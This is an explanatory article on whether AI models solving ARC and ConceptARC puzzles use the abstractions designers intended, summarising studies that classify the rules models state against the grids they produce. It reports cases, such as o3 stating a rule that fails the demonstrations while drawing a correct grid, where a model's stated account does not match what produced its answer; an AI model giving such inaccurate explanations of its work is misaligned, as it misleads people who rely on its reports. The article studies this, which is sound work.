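# Whether AI models solve abstraction puzzles using the abstractions humans intend

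## The puzzles, how they are scored, and the question

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles made of small coloured grids. The AI researcher François Chollet published it in 2019 to test how well a person or a program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples. It now goes by the name ARC-AGI-1, because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has since brought out two harder versions. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can pick up any skill as efficiently as people do.)

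The best AI models now match or beat ordinary people on the first version. But the score depends only on whether the final grid is right. A solver can reach the right grid through the idea the puzzle's designer intended, or through another pattern that happens to give the same answer. Researchers have only recently begun to check which the models use.

### What a task looks like

Chollet calls each puzzle a task. A task starts with a few demonstrations, each a pair of grids showing the "before" and "after" of a transformation, and a single hidden rule governs all of them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the benchmark, reports that tasks typically have three to five demonstrations. The solver then gets the "before" grid of a test pair and has to draw the whole "after" grid, with no list of answers to choose from. Often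 the solver has to work out the size of that grid as well. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours.

One example is a task from ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles that Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). In each of its three demonstrations, the input grid holds several shapes, one above another, and the output is the same grid without the highest and lowest shapes. One person who solved it described copying the grid and then removing the "topmost and bottom-most shapes". That is the intended abstraction, the general concept on which the designer built the task. The task is the first example in *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* by Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), a study of the rules that models give for their answers. Beger and colleagues expect a person who has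 grasped the abstraction to handle new cases whatever the size, shape, colour, position or number of the objects.

Here is the "before" grid of a made-up demonstration of the same kind, written in digits:

```
0 0 0 0 0 0
0 2 2 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 1 0
0 0 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0 0
```

In the "after" grid every 2 and every 3 has become a 0, and the block of 1s has not moved. The digits stand for colours, with 0 for black (the background), 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green, and so on up to 9. Language models usually receive ARC tasks in this numerical encoding, while people see a coloured picture. The choice of digits is arbitrary, and the puzzle would be the same if red were 7. But digits have properties that colours lack. Three is greater than two and five is odd, while green is not greater than red in any sense that matters to the task. The text also loses some of the picture's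 spatial layout, because two cells that touch vertically in the picture end up a full row of characters apart.

### Scoring

The usual measure is output accuracy, the share of tasks on which the solver's grid matches the reference grid exactly. A grid with one wrong cell out of 900 scores the same as a blank answer. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the rationale is that an approximately correct answer is not good enough in many real situations.

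The grid must also be in the requested layout. Beger and colleagues followed ARC Prize's practice and failed any answer in another layout, such as one with brackets around the rows, even though layout has nothing to do with abstraction. They then checked how much this had affected the scores. For most models the difference was small. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 lost the most, and in one setting its accuracy rises from 60.2 to 72.5 percent when other layouts are accepted.

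Scores also depend on how many tries the solver gets. Pass@1 allows one answer, while pass@2, the ARC Prize rule, allows two and requires only one to be correct. Moskvichev and colleagues allowed three, and their human participants averaged about 91 percent across the benchmark's concepts. When Beger and colleagues counted only first guesses, using unpublished data from the same study, the figure was 73 percent. A claim that a model has reached "human level" therefore means little unless we know how many tries the model and the humans each had.

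### Chollet's aim and core knowledge

Chollet thought that a system could do well on the AI benchmarks of 2019 through scale alone, without understanding much. His complaint draws on a distinction in psychology between crystallized intelligence, the ability to apply learned skills to familiar problems, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems with little prior knowledge and few examples. Chollet wanted to measure fluid intelligence. According to Vahdati and colleagues, his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills in unfamiliar situations, given limited experience and its initial knowledge.

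For a comparison between people and machines to be fair on those terms, the puzzles should need only knowledge that everyone has. Chollet borrowed a list from developmental psychology, where Elizabeth Spelke and others had argued that humans are born with, or very early acquire, a few systems of "core knowledge". ARC assumes these:

- Objects: the world divides into things that persist over time, move along continuous paths and affect one another on contact.
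- Number: small quantities, and notions such as "largest" or "fewer than".
- Basic geometry and space: lines, simple shapes, symmetry, one thing being inside another.

Spelke's list also includes the knowledge that some things are agents with goals. Moskvichev and colleagues say Chollet left this out of the assumptions behind ARC, while Vahdati and colleagues count it among them. Either way, a solver should not need language, school mathematics or cultural knowledge.

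Core knowledge also affects which rules a solver can find. To find the rule "remove the topmost object," a solver must first divide the grid into objects. A solver that works on rows, columns and digit values can still find a rule that fits the examples, but that rule won't be about objects.

### ConceptARC

Chollet's corpus has 1,000 tasks, 800 of which he released publicly. Moskvichev and colleagues saw two problems with using it to test whether a solver has grasped a concept. Many of the tasks are hard even for people, so a low score may hide real progress. The tasks are also not organised by concept. A program that solves one puzzle involving counting may have counted or used a trick that works only on that puzzle, and the corpus has no systematic set of further counting puzzles to check which it did.

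To fix this, they picked 16 concepts and wrote ten new tasks by hand for each. The concepts include "above and below", "inside and outside", "count", "extend to boundary", "clean up" and "top and bottom". Each task has three different test grids, which makes 480 test items. Beger and colleagues count each test grid as a task, so their "480 tasks" are the same items. The tasks for a single concept vary a good deal. In one task about sameness, the rule keeps only the objects that share a shape. In another, it keeps the lines that share an orientation. In a third, a grey line splits each grid in two, and the output contains both halves if they are identical and only the left half if they are not.

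The tasks were designed to be easy for people. Moskvichev and colleagues recruited participants online, excluded those who failed the simplest items or wrote nonsense explanations, and kept 415. With three guesses allowed, these people averaged over 90 percent on 11 of the concepts and over 80 percent on the other five. OpenAI's GPT-4, which received the puzzles as digits, scored below 30 percent on all but one concept.

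Moskvichev and colleagues grouped tasks this way because a trick might work on one task but probably not on ten different ones. They thought it "highly unlikely" that a program could solve most of a concept group using shortcuts, meaning patterns that give right answers on the examples at hand but fail on close variants. They conceded that shortcuts can solve a few tasks (in some, copying the test grid unchanged is the correct answer) and that a few others have more than one reasonable solution. Their argument about shortcuts was hard to test in 2023 because no machine came near a high score.

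### How the scores rose

That changed with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In December 2024, Chollet and colleagues, working with OpenAI, reported results for o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model, on 100 ARC tasks outside the public sets. It got 76 percent right on a low-effort setting and 88 percent on a high-effort one. The best program in that year's ARC Prize competition had scored about 54 percent on a different set of 100 tasks, and the $600,000 grand prize was for scoring above 85 percent. o3-preview was not eligible because it could not run on the competition's server and took far too long. Chollet nonetheless called the result "a genuine breakthrough".

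How this compares with a typical person is somewhat uncertain because reports of average human accuracy differ. Beger and colleagues put it at 64 percent on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set, while Vahdati and colleagues put it at 77 percent, although both cite the same human study. The "100 percent" often listed as the human score on ARC leaderboards is a different measure. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, panels of people collectively solved every task, while the average individual scored 60 percent.

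Scores on ConceptARC jumped in the same way. With digits as input and one try per item, Beger and colleagues measured 14.6 percent for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, and 77.1 percent for the released version of o3 at medium effort. People scored the 73 percent mentioned above, also with one try per item, but they worked from pictures.

Scores have kept rising since. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the original format, but its tasks require more steps of reasoning and have rules that depend on context. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, level with the earlier top scores on both. These scores leave little room for improvement on either version.

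ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static grids with small games that come without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent, as The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent under the standard test conditions and 99.9 percent when the software around the model preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These percentages are not comparable with those for the first two versions, because they depend on how many moves a player needs as well as on whether it finishes.

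The cause of the rise in scores is harder to establish. Vahdati and colleagues, writing before the most recent results, could not determine whether larger models score higher because they reason better or because of contamination (test material, or something close to it, in their training data) and tuning to the benchmark. ARC was designed to distinguish better reasoning from these other causes of high scores.

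### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, a person's score on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. A score can overstate competence, as when a pupil has memorised the answer key, or understate it, as when a pupil's pencil breaks during the test.

ARC answers must match the solution exactly, so a person can understand the idea behind a puzzle and still get no credit. In the ConceptARC study, one participant, whose task was in effect to copy an object into a rectangle, copied it correctly but then deleted the original. Moskvichev and colleagues call this a near miss, since the person had plainly understood the idea of copying.

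Something similar may be happening with models. In the "count" group, where the answer is often a single short row or column, o3 got 80 percent right with digits as input and the option of running Python code, against 61 percent for people. In the "clean up" group, where the solver has to remove stray cells and reproduce the rest of a large grid, o3 got 46.7 percent against 89 percent for people. Beger and colleagues take this as a strong sign that models have trouble producing complex grids, regardless of how well they understand the concept. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't rule out a simpler explanation, that models are worse at telling an object from the noise around it.

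The opposite failure, a right answer without the intended concept, is harder to spot because nothing looks wrong. In the made-up demonstration above, "remove the top and bottom shapes", "keep the blue shape" and "keep the largest shape" all give the correct output. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, by Beger, Fu and colleagues, shows a case from a real task. On what appears to be the top-and-bottom task described above, o3 once produced the correct grid but wrote a rule that fails on two of the three demonstrations. Under output accuracy, this counts as a success. The question is therefore whether a model that gets the grid right used the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind.

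## Why a correct grid does not show which rule was used

In the made-up puzzle from the last section, a second demonstration with a small red shape in the middle would rule out "keep the blue shape" and "keep the largest shape", but not "remove the top and bottom shapes". Other rules would also fit both demonstrations, and a correct answer on a test grid rules out fewer of them than one might expect.

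### The rules that fit

Treat a rule as a function *h* that turns any input grid into an output grid. Let *H* be the rules a solver might consider, and let *D* be the demonstrations, each a pair (*x*, *y*) of an input and its output. The rules that fit the demonstrations are then

C(*D*) = { *h* in *H* : *h*(*x*) = *y* for every pair (*x*, *y*) in *D* }

The designer's rule, *r*, is in this set. Suppose the solver now gets a test input *t* and draws the correct grid, *r*(*t*). The rules still in play are

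{ *h* in C(*D*) : *h*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) }

A correct grid rules out only the rules that would give a different output from the intended rule on the test input. Two rules that give the same output on the test input get the same score, even if their outputs differ on every grid outside the task.

Even a tiny puzzle leaves many rules that fit the examples. Suppose every input is a row of three cells in ten colours and every output is a single cell. There are 1,000 possible rows, so if a rule can assign any colour to any row, there are 10^1000 rules. Three demonstrations fix the output for three rows, which leaves 10^997. A correct test answer fixes a fourth and leaves 10^996. Nearly all of these are arbitrary tables that nobody would write down, so 10^996 is not a count of plausible alternatives. Still, the examples alone can't determine the rule, so the solver has to prefer some rules to others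 before it sees the examples.

Even this assumes that the solver's rule fits the demonstrations, and the rule o3 stated in the last section's example did not.

The two best programs from ARC's 2020 competition searched directly for members of C(*D*). According to Moskvichev and colleagues, the programs chained together hand-written grid operations (the winner had 142) until a chain turned the demonstration inputs into the right outputs. Whether that chain also matched the designer's idea depended largely on which operations the programmers had supplied.

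### Goodman's riddle and the simplicity principle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known statement of this problem in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Every emerald examined so far is green, so we expect the next one to be green. Goodman defined a new word, "grue", for anything that is either green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before that date. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

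An ARC equivalent would be "output the middle colour, unless the row begins with 9, in which case output 0". If no row in the demonstrations begins with 9, this rule fits them all.

Simplicity can pick out a rule only once we have settled on a vocabulary. The grue-like rule seems more complicated because it has an exception, but Goodman argued that this depends on the words one starts with. He used "bleen" for the reverse of "grue" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green). Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and otherwise bleen, so to that person green would be the concept with the exception.

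ARC's puzzles are built on core knowledge of objects, small numbers and spatial relations. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study of stated rules described above, lists a "simplicity principle" among the test's assumptions. It holds that if a simple combination of core notions fits the demonstrations, it is a better description than a more complex one. "Simple" here therefore means simple in terms of those core notions. For a language model that receives digits and was trained on a lot of code, sorting and counting values might be just as elementary.

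*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) sketches a solver that generates candidate programs, ranks those that fit the demonstrations by a criterion such as simplicity or likelihood, and submits answers from the top three. Chollet did not expect the simplest program that fits the demonstrations to generalise well to the test. He suggested that the ranking could be learned from programs that had solved earlier tasks. The solver would then, in effect, be learning the kinds of rules ARC's designers tend to have in mind.

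### The middle colour

One ConceptARC task shows how a model can miss the intended rule and still produce the correct grid. The input is a row of coloured cells and the output is a single cell. One human participant described the rule as "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input".

Beger and colleagues gave three models the task as digits, with a medium reasoning budget and access to Python. OpenAI's o3 answered that the output is the middle element of the list, and the researchers counted this as the intended rule even though o3 had phrased it as a list index. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the values that occur least often, sorting them in ascending order, and returning the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fits all the demonstrations and gave the correct test grid. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a very similar rule and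 also got the grid right.

Some made-up rows show how the two rules can agree, and where they part:

| Input row | Middle colour | Second smallest of the least frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 3 6 3 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 2 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 7 7 7 4 | 7 | 4 |

Each value in the first row occurs once, and the second smallest is in the middle only because the row is in ascending order. In the second row, 6 is the only rare value. The third row is the first with two cells swapped, and the rules give different answers for it. Changing a colour can have the same effect. If the middle cell of the first row were 9 instead of 5, the intended answer would be 9, but Claude's rule would give 8. Neither change would make the puzzle harder for a person looking at the coloured picture.

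A test row of three different colours can be arranged in six orders. Two of those put the middle value in the middle cell, so the two rules agree a third of the time. A designer who builds the test row in the same style as the demonstrations may well keep to those two orders without noticing, because someone thinking about position has no reason to check whether the digits are in order.

### When only a few outputs are plausible

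Some tasks leave so few plausible outputs that a solver can succeed by luck. In one task from ConceptARC's "horizontal and vertical" group, the answer seems to involve a cyan line along the top of the grid or down its right side, depending on the orientation of the coloured pieces. o3 instead based its rule on whether the grid already contained a cyan cell. Beger and colleagues point out that a rule like this will be right about half the time.

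If a rule that ignores the concept has a one-in-two chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it passes all *k* tests with probability (1/2)^*k*. This is 50 percent for one test, 12.5 percent for three and about 0.1 percent for ten. With *m* equally likely outputs, the probability is (1/*m*)^*k*. A solver that applies the intended rule without mistakes always passes, so in the one-in-two case each pass doubles the odds that the solver has the intended rule. Even odds become two to one after one pass and eight to one after three.

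In practice the evidence is often weaker than this. Most tasks in Chollet's original corpus have only one test grid, so the odds double only once. Extra tries weaken the evidence further. If only two outputs are plausible and the solver may submit two answers for each grid, it can submit both and pass every time, however many test grids there are. Chollet originally allowed three tries, partly because some tasks may be slightly ambiguous, but this also lets a solver pass by guessing between two options.

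Tests of the same task also may not be independent. In a ConceptARC task about overlapping shapes, Claude had to find the shape at the bottom of the pile. It chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This often works because a partly covered shape shows fewer of its cells. According to Beger and colleagues, the rule fits the demonstrations and would also give the right answer on the task's other test grids. Passing all three tests is therefore no better evidence that a model used the intended rule than passing one. The density rule would fail if the bottom shape were a solid square with one corner covered and the top shape were a hollow frame, because the frame would have the lower density.

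A large, detailed, correct output is good evidence that the solver wasn't guessing, because nobody draws 200 cells correctly by luck. But the solver could still have used a rule other than the intended one that produces the same 200 cells.

### The RAVEN puzzles

Researchers had already run into this problem with an older kind of puzzle. Each puzzle in Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s, shows a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from a set of options. In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2021) describes how AI researchers generated such puzzles by computer to train neural networks. One collection, RAVEN, had 70,000 puzzles with eight options each. Its creators made each of the seven wrong options by changing a single attribute of the right one.

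If each wrong option changes one attribute of the right one, a model can find the answer from the options alone. Suppose the right option is a large black pentagon, and three of the wrong options change its shape, two its shading and two its size. Then five of the eight options are pentagons, six are black and six are large. Choosing the most common value of each attribute gives the large black pentagon without using the matrix.

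Hu and colleagues, who found the flaw, trained a network on the eight answer options without the matrix. It scored about 90 percent, where random guessing would give 12.5 percent. College students who saw the whole puzzle averaged about 84 percent. This showed that the shortcut was available, but not that networks which saw the whole puzzle had relied on it. Hu and colleagues then built a version with unbiased options. Some methods that had done well on RAVEN did much worse on it, which suggests that some networks had used the shortcut. Mitchell concluded that accuracy alone can be a misleading measure.

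An ARC solver can't use this trick because it has no options to compare and must draw the answer itself, but that rules out only this one shortcut. Mitchell's group also took programs that had beaten human accuracy on RAVEN and tested them on many variations of a single concept. Moskvichev and colleagues, who built ConceptARC to apply the same method to ARC, report that the programs had not learned concepts that carried over to the variations.

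### What ten tasks per concept can and cannot fix

Researchers usually test a machine-learning system by splitting one pool of examples at random into training and test sets. An accidental pattern that runs through the pool will be in both sets, so a system that has learned the pattern will pass. By contrast, the ten tasks for each ConceptARC concept differ on purpose. Moskvichev and colleagues wrote them by hand because they thought a program that could invent interesting variations on a concept would already have to understand it.

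Testing a solver on ten tasks is a good way to catch a trick that it reuses from task to task. A trick with a 50% chance of solving each task would solve all ten only about once in a thousand times.

A solver can use a different rule for each task, because each task comes with its own demonstrations and the solver can search them afresh for any rule that fits. Ten correct answers on "top and bottom" could come from the intended concept every time, or from size in one task, colour values in another and density in a third. In terms of the sets above, C(*D*) is different for every task. A reasoning model that tries out many hypotheses before it answers is well suited to finding a rule that fits. Varying the tasks makes a solver with a single shortcut unlikely to score well, but it is much less effective against a solver that is good at finding new shortcuts. Beger and colleagues read the rules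 o3 gave and found that, on tasks presented as digits, about 27 percent of its correct grids came with a rule other than the intended one.

Three test grids per task should help, since a rule that fits the demonstrations by accident has three chances to fail. They help more when the grids differ more from each other, but the density rule would have given the correct output on all three.

Chollet had proposed a more thorough remedy in 2019, which was to replace the fixed test with a generator of test inputs. The solver would request new inputs and get feedback on each answer until it could reliably solve any input the generator produced. Its score would be the amount of feedback it needed. Each new input can eliminate more rival rules, but only if the generator varies the features those rules depend on. For example, if a generator of middle-colour rows always put the digits in ascending order,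 its three-cell rows would never expose Claude's rule.

### Tasks that are genuinely ambiguous

So far the designer's rule has counted as the right one, but a sensible person could sometimes infer a different rule from the demonstrations. Designers of ARC-style puzzles know this and have to decide which rule to score as correct.

*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) is a set of 200 ARC-style tasks based on analogies with real objects and physical phenomena. When several rules fit the examples, Chen and colleagues say they choose the one that is most natural to people, closest to everyday concepts and easiest to grasp. One task is based on Kepler's second law, which says that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Some lines in the grids are irregular, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this might seem to allow more than one answer. They maintain that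 the answer is unique because any line the solver has to add is straight. But a solver has to guess that convention, and only one of six human participants solved the task.

In a task like this, a solver may get the grid wrong only because it chose a different reasonable convention. The same can happen in a more ordinary puzzle, such as the top-and-bottom task from the last section. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, with colour value as a tie-breaker, and removed the first two. Beger and colleagues found that this rule fits every demonstration, but it produced the wrong test grid. Output accuracy therefore credits an unintended rule that fits the demonstrations only when it produces the same test grid as the designer's rule.

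Mistakes in the puzzles can also make it harder to tell which rule was used. One ConceptARC task has a misplaced cell in a demonstration, so the intended rule presumably doesn't fit the task's examples exactly. Leaving that task out made almost no difference to the scores. People do seem able to read most of ConceptARC as its designers intended, since at least one participant stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 items. But other readings of those items could also be reasonable.

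### Whether the human rule is the right standard

Beger and colleagues do not consider Claude's middle-colour rule a mistake if it fits everything Claude was shown. They label such rules "unintended" only to record that they differ from the rule people had in mind. The disagreement is over how much that difference matters.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that when a language model does as well as people but in a different way, the difference alone doesn't show that its solution lacks generality. They call the assumption that it does "mechanistic chauvinism". In their example, a model that has learned a general algorithm for addition can add, even if no human adds that way, whereas a model that has memorised a huge table of sums can't, because it fails on sums outside the table.

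Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thought is the only clear example of thought we have, and so the only possible standard. They reply that human abilities are a good place to start looking but shouldn't be a condition of success. If the definition of an ability includes how humans physically implement it, no language model could have it, and there would be nothing left to investigate.

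They do not discuss ARC, and their argument is a better defence of some unintended rules than of others. For a task about "inside and outside", Gemini decided which cells were outside by checking whether the background next to them connects to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues treat this as a stand-in for the concept of containment. But being outside a closed outline more or less means being connected to the edge, so it seems harsh to fault a model for spelling that out. The better objection is that the rule recolours only cells that directly touch the outside background. If a solid three-by-three block were outside the outline, the rule would recolour its border but not its centre cell. This shows that the rule does not generalise, without any appeal to how humans think.

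Claude's middle-colour rule is harder to defend on these grounds, because it is a different function that happens to agree with "middle" on some rows, not an unfamiliar way to find the middle. Millière and Rathkopf ask for a robust strategy that generalises, and this one fails to find the middle when two cells trade places.

A defender could answer that Claude's rule generalises perfectly well as a rule about rare values. This is Goodman's riddle again, because we can't say whether a rule generalises until we have said which further cases count and what their right answers are. The demonstrations don't determine either, so in ARC the designer decides both. It is therefore hard to avoid the human standard when judging *what* the solver should compute, though Millière and Rathkopf make a good case for dropping it when judging *how* the solver computes it.

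Mitchell's group gives further reasons for caring about human concepts, although these do not directly address the chauvinism argument. Beger and colleagues accept that non-human reasoning is sometimes welcome, for instance when a system looks for new patterns in protein data. They argue that a system working with people needs the abstractions people use, both to generalise as people expect and to explain its answers in terms they can follow. In her essay *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, Mitchell points out that a concept such as "on top of" extends from physical objects to social hierarchies and singing at the top of one's voice. She thinks such concepts let people decide how to act in new situations. A rule about cell density does not obviously extend in this way. It is unclear whether a model that uses the density rule in a grid puzzle also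 lacks the broader concept, since it may have the concept but not have needed it there.

The most practical argument comes from Chollet, who hoped that a program able to solve ARC would let people program a computer to do what they expect by showing it a few examples. Someone who picks out the middle item three times wants the middle item the fourth time. A system that has learned "the second smallest of the rarest" will eventually pick a different item, and its three correct answers will have given the person no warning.

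## Rules written by models and people, read and classified

The most direct way to learn which rule a model used is to ask it and have people read the answer. Beger and colleagues did this with the ConceptARC puzzles and three 2025 reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They released the study in October 2025 and have since revised and retitled it, adding repeated runs. In all, they labelled by hand the rules in 5,760 model responses, half to puzzles written as digits and half to puzzles shown as images.

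### How the study worked

For the digit puzzles, the researchers reused the prompt from the ARC Prize evaluation of o3-preview. They gave the model each of the 480 items without any earlier items in view. The model had one try per item to return a transformation rule in ordinary language and the final grid.

In the main comparison, all three models could write and run Python code. o3 ran at OpenAI's "medium" effort, and the researchers gave Claude and Gemini 16,000 tokens for reasoning to approximate that level. All three ran at temperature 1, so the same prompt could produce a different answer each time.

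The human rules came from the original ConceptARC study. Participants drew the output in an editor, and Moskvichev and colleagues collected a written rule from those who solved the task. Beger's team used only the data from first attempts.

Each rule then got one of three labels:

- Correct-intended: the rule fits the demonstrations and captures the abstraction the task was built on.
- Correct-unintended: the rule fits the demonstrations through some other pattern.
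- Incorrect: the rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

The team left rules unclassified if they were missing or too unclear to judge. One team member labeled each rule and a second reviewed the label. When the two disagreed or were unsure, the team discussed the rule until reaching a consensus.

The top-and-bottom task from the first section drew all three labels. These are the rules that one person and the three models wrote for it, in paraphrase:

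| Written by | Rule | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Keep the grid the same size and take away only the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
| Claude | Take away the highest and lowest coloured regions and leave the ones between them | Correct-intended |
| Gemini | Sort the shapes by number of cells, break ties by colour value, and take away the first two | Correct-unintended |
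| o3 | Find the smallest cell count of any shape and take away every shape of that size | Incorrect |

The made-up demonstration in the first section had a red shape of two cells at the top, a blue one of six in the middle and a green one of three at the bottom. Gemini's rule correctly removes red and green, so it is consistent with the demonstration. o3's rule removes only red, because green is one cell larger than red, so that demonstration alone is enough to refute it.

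The label describes how the rule relates to the demonstrations and the concept, not whether the test grid was correct (Gemini's was wrong).

### What came with the correct grids

With Python available, o3 got 75.6 percent of the grids right, Gemini 60.4 percent and Claude 55.0 percent. People got 73 percent on their first try. Beger and colleagues report the labels as percentages of each model's correct grids and of its wrong grids. Converting these to numbers of items out of 480 (arithmetic, rounded to whole items) gives:

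| | o3 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct grids** | **363** | **264** | **290** |
| Intended rule | 264 | 212 | 210 |
| Unintended rule | 76 | 25 | 57 |
| Incorrect rule | 23 | 24 | 23 |
| Unclassified | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Wrong grids** | **117** | **216** | **190** |
| Intended rule | 11 | 64 | 11 |
| Unintended rule | 61 | 45 | 48 |
| Incorrect rule | 42 | 78 | 124 |
| Unclassified | 3 | 29 | 7 |

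An unintended or incorrect rule accompanied about 27 percent of o3's correct grids, 19 percent of Claude's and 28 percent of Gemini's. For people the figure was about 7 percent, or 8.9 percent if we leave out the human rules that nobody could classify. (Elsewhere the paper counts 122 unintended and 122 incorrect rules among 2,456 classified human ones, which would make it 9.9 percent. The discrepancy is too small to matter here.)

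Nearly all of the gap between people and the two models with the highest shares, o3 and Gemini, comes from unintended rules. Among classified rules that came with a correct grid, 3.9 percent of the human ones were unintended, against 20.9 percent for o3 and 19.7 percent for Gemini. These models were good at finding a pattern that fit the examples, but it was often not the one the designer intended. Their rules were incorrect only slightly more often than people's (6.3 percent for o3 and 7.9 percent for Gemini, against 5.0 percent). Someone who draws the right grid but writes a rule that doesn't fit the examples has probably just described it badly. Claude had fewer unintended rules than the other two models (9.5 percent of its correct grids) and more incorrect ones (9.1 percent).

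Unintended rules were much more common for some concepts than for others. Averaged over the 16 concepts, about 30 percent of the models' fitting rules were unintended, but the share was 71 percent for shapes stacked on top of one another, 52 percent for "clean up", and 45 percent for "horizontal and vertical".

In the first section, o3 did badly on the "clean up" group, and the researchers blamed the difficulty of producing large grids. But if more than half of the models' fitting rules for that group don't capture the idea of cleaning up, grid production can't be the whole problem. The models also seem to have trouble telling noise from pattern.

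### How often the models found the intended rule

Output accuracy can mislead in both directions, so a better measure of grasp is how often a model stated the intended rule at all, whatever happened to the grid. The counts above give this by simple addition:

- o3: 264 + 11 = 275 items, or about 57 percent, against an accuracy of 75.6 percent.
- Gemini: 210 + 11 = 221 items, or about 46 percent, against an accuracy of 60.4 percent.
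- Claude: 212 + 64 = 276 items, or 57.5 percent, against an accuracy of 55.0 percent.

So o3 and Claude stated the intended rule equally often, although o3's accuracy was 20 points higher. The rules suggest that o3 was better at carrying out the rule it had found and at finding some other rule that worked when it missed the intended one. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy could therefore overstate o3's advantage in abstract reasoning.

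Some of the 64 wrong grids that Claude paired with an intended rule may have failed only on layout. When other grid layouts are also accepted, Claude's accuracy in this setting rises from 55.0 to 59.2 percent, a gain of about 20 items that puts it slightly above its rate of intended rules. Even if all 20 of those items came with an intended rule, there would be about 44 left where Claude described the right transformation but drew the wrong grid.

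The same counts show how often each kind of rule led to a correct grid:

| Share of rules that came with a correct grid (arithmetic) | o3 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 96% | 77% | 95% |
| Unintended rule | 55% | 36% | 54% |
| Incorrect rule | 35% | 24% | 16% |

When o3 or Gemini stated the intended rule, its output grid was nearly always correct, compared with a little over half the time when it stated an unintended rule. Since o3 rarely produced a wrong grid after stating the intended rule, most of its failures with unintended rules probably happened because the rule was wrong for the test grid, not because o3 misapplied it.

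In the previous section's example, an unintended rule had an even chance of passing each test, so one correct grid doubled the odds in favour of the intended rule. The o3 figures are close to that. Among all of o3's rules that fit the demonstrations, intended rules outnumbered unintended ones by 2 to 1. Among those with a correct grid, the ratio was about 3.5 to 1, so a correct grid raised the odds by a factor of about 1.7. A correct grid is therefore some evidence that o3 had the designer's idea, but quite weak evidence for a test scored entirely on correct grids.

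### More reasoning

If unintended rules are a sign of haste, they should become rarer when a model reasons for longer. The researchers labelled o3's rules at low and medium effort, with and without Python. These are numbers of items out of 480, again by arithmetic from the published percentages:

| o3 setting | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
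| Low effort | 328 | 257 | 99 | 118 | 6 |
| Medium effort | 370 | 262 | 136 | 81 | 1 |
| Low effort, Python | 326 | 230 | 133 | 100 | 17 |
| Medium effort, Python | 363 | 275 | 137 | 65 | 3 |

Without Python, raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium produced 42 more correct grids but only five more intended rules. The number of incorrect rules fell by 37, while unintended rules rose by 37. This suggests that more reasoning helped o3 find a rule that fits the examples but hardly helped it find the one the designer intended.

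With Python, by contrast, the same step increased correct grids by 37 and intended rules by 45, while the number of unintended rules barely changed. The 17 rules at low effort that nobody could classify may account for some of the increase in intended rules, but not most of it.

It isn't clear why the two comparisons differ. o3 was run on the full set only once in each setting, and its rules vary a lot from run to run, so chance probably explains part of the difference. Beger and colleagues conclude that with digits as input, effort improves both accuracy and rules more than Python does. The table supports this, although without Python, nearly all of the improvement in rules comes from rules moving from "incorrect" to "unintended".

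They lacked the resources to test o3's high-effort setting or give Claude and Gemini larger budgets, and they say these changes could well produce more intended rules. The two comparisons in the table conflict, so they don't settle whether that is right.

### Running the same puzzles again

With only one answer per item, it is unclear whether a model that wrote an unintended rule had missed the concept or just happened to write a different rule that time. To check, the researchers ran 48 items three times on each model, at medium effort and without Python. The items were all three test grids from the first task in each of the 16 concept groups.

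| | o3 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grid | 74.3% | 61.1% | 68.8% |
| Intended rule | 59.9% | 59.0% | 56.1% |
| Unintended rule | 31.7% | 19.4% | 36.4% |
| Same result for the grid (right or wrong) in all three runs | 81.3% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Same rule label in all three runs | 54.3% | 54.2% | 56.4% |

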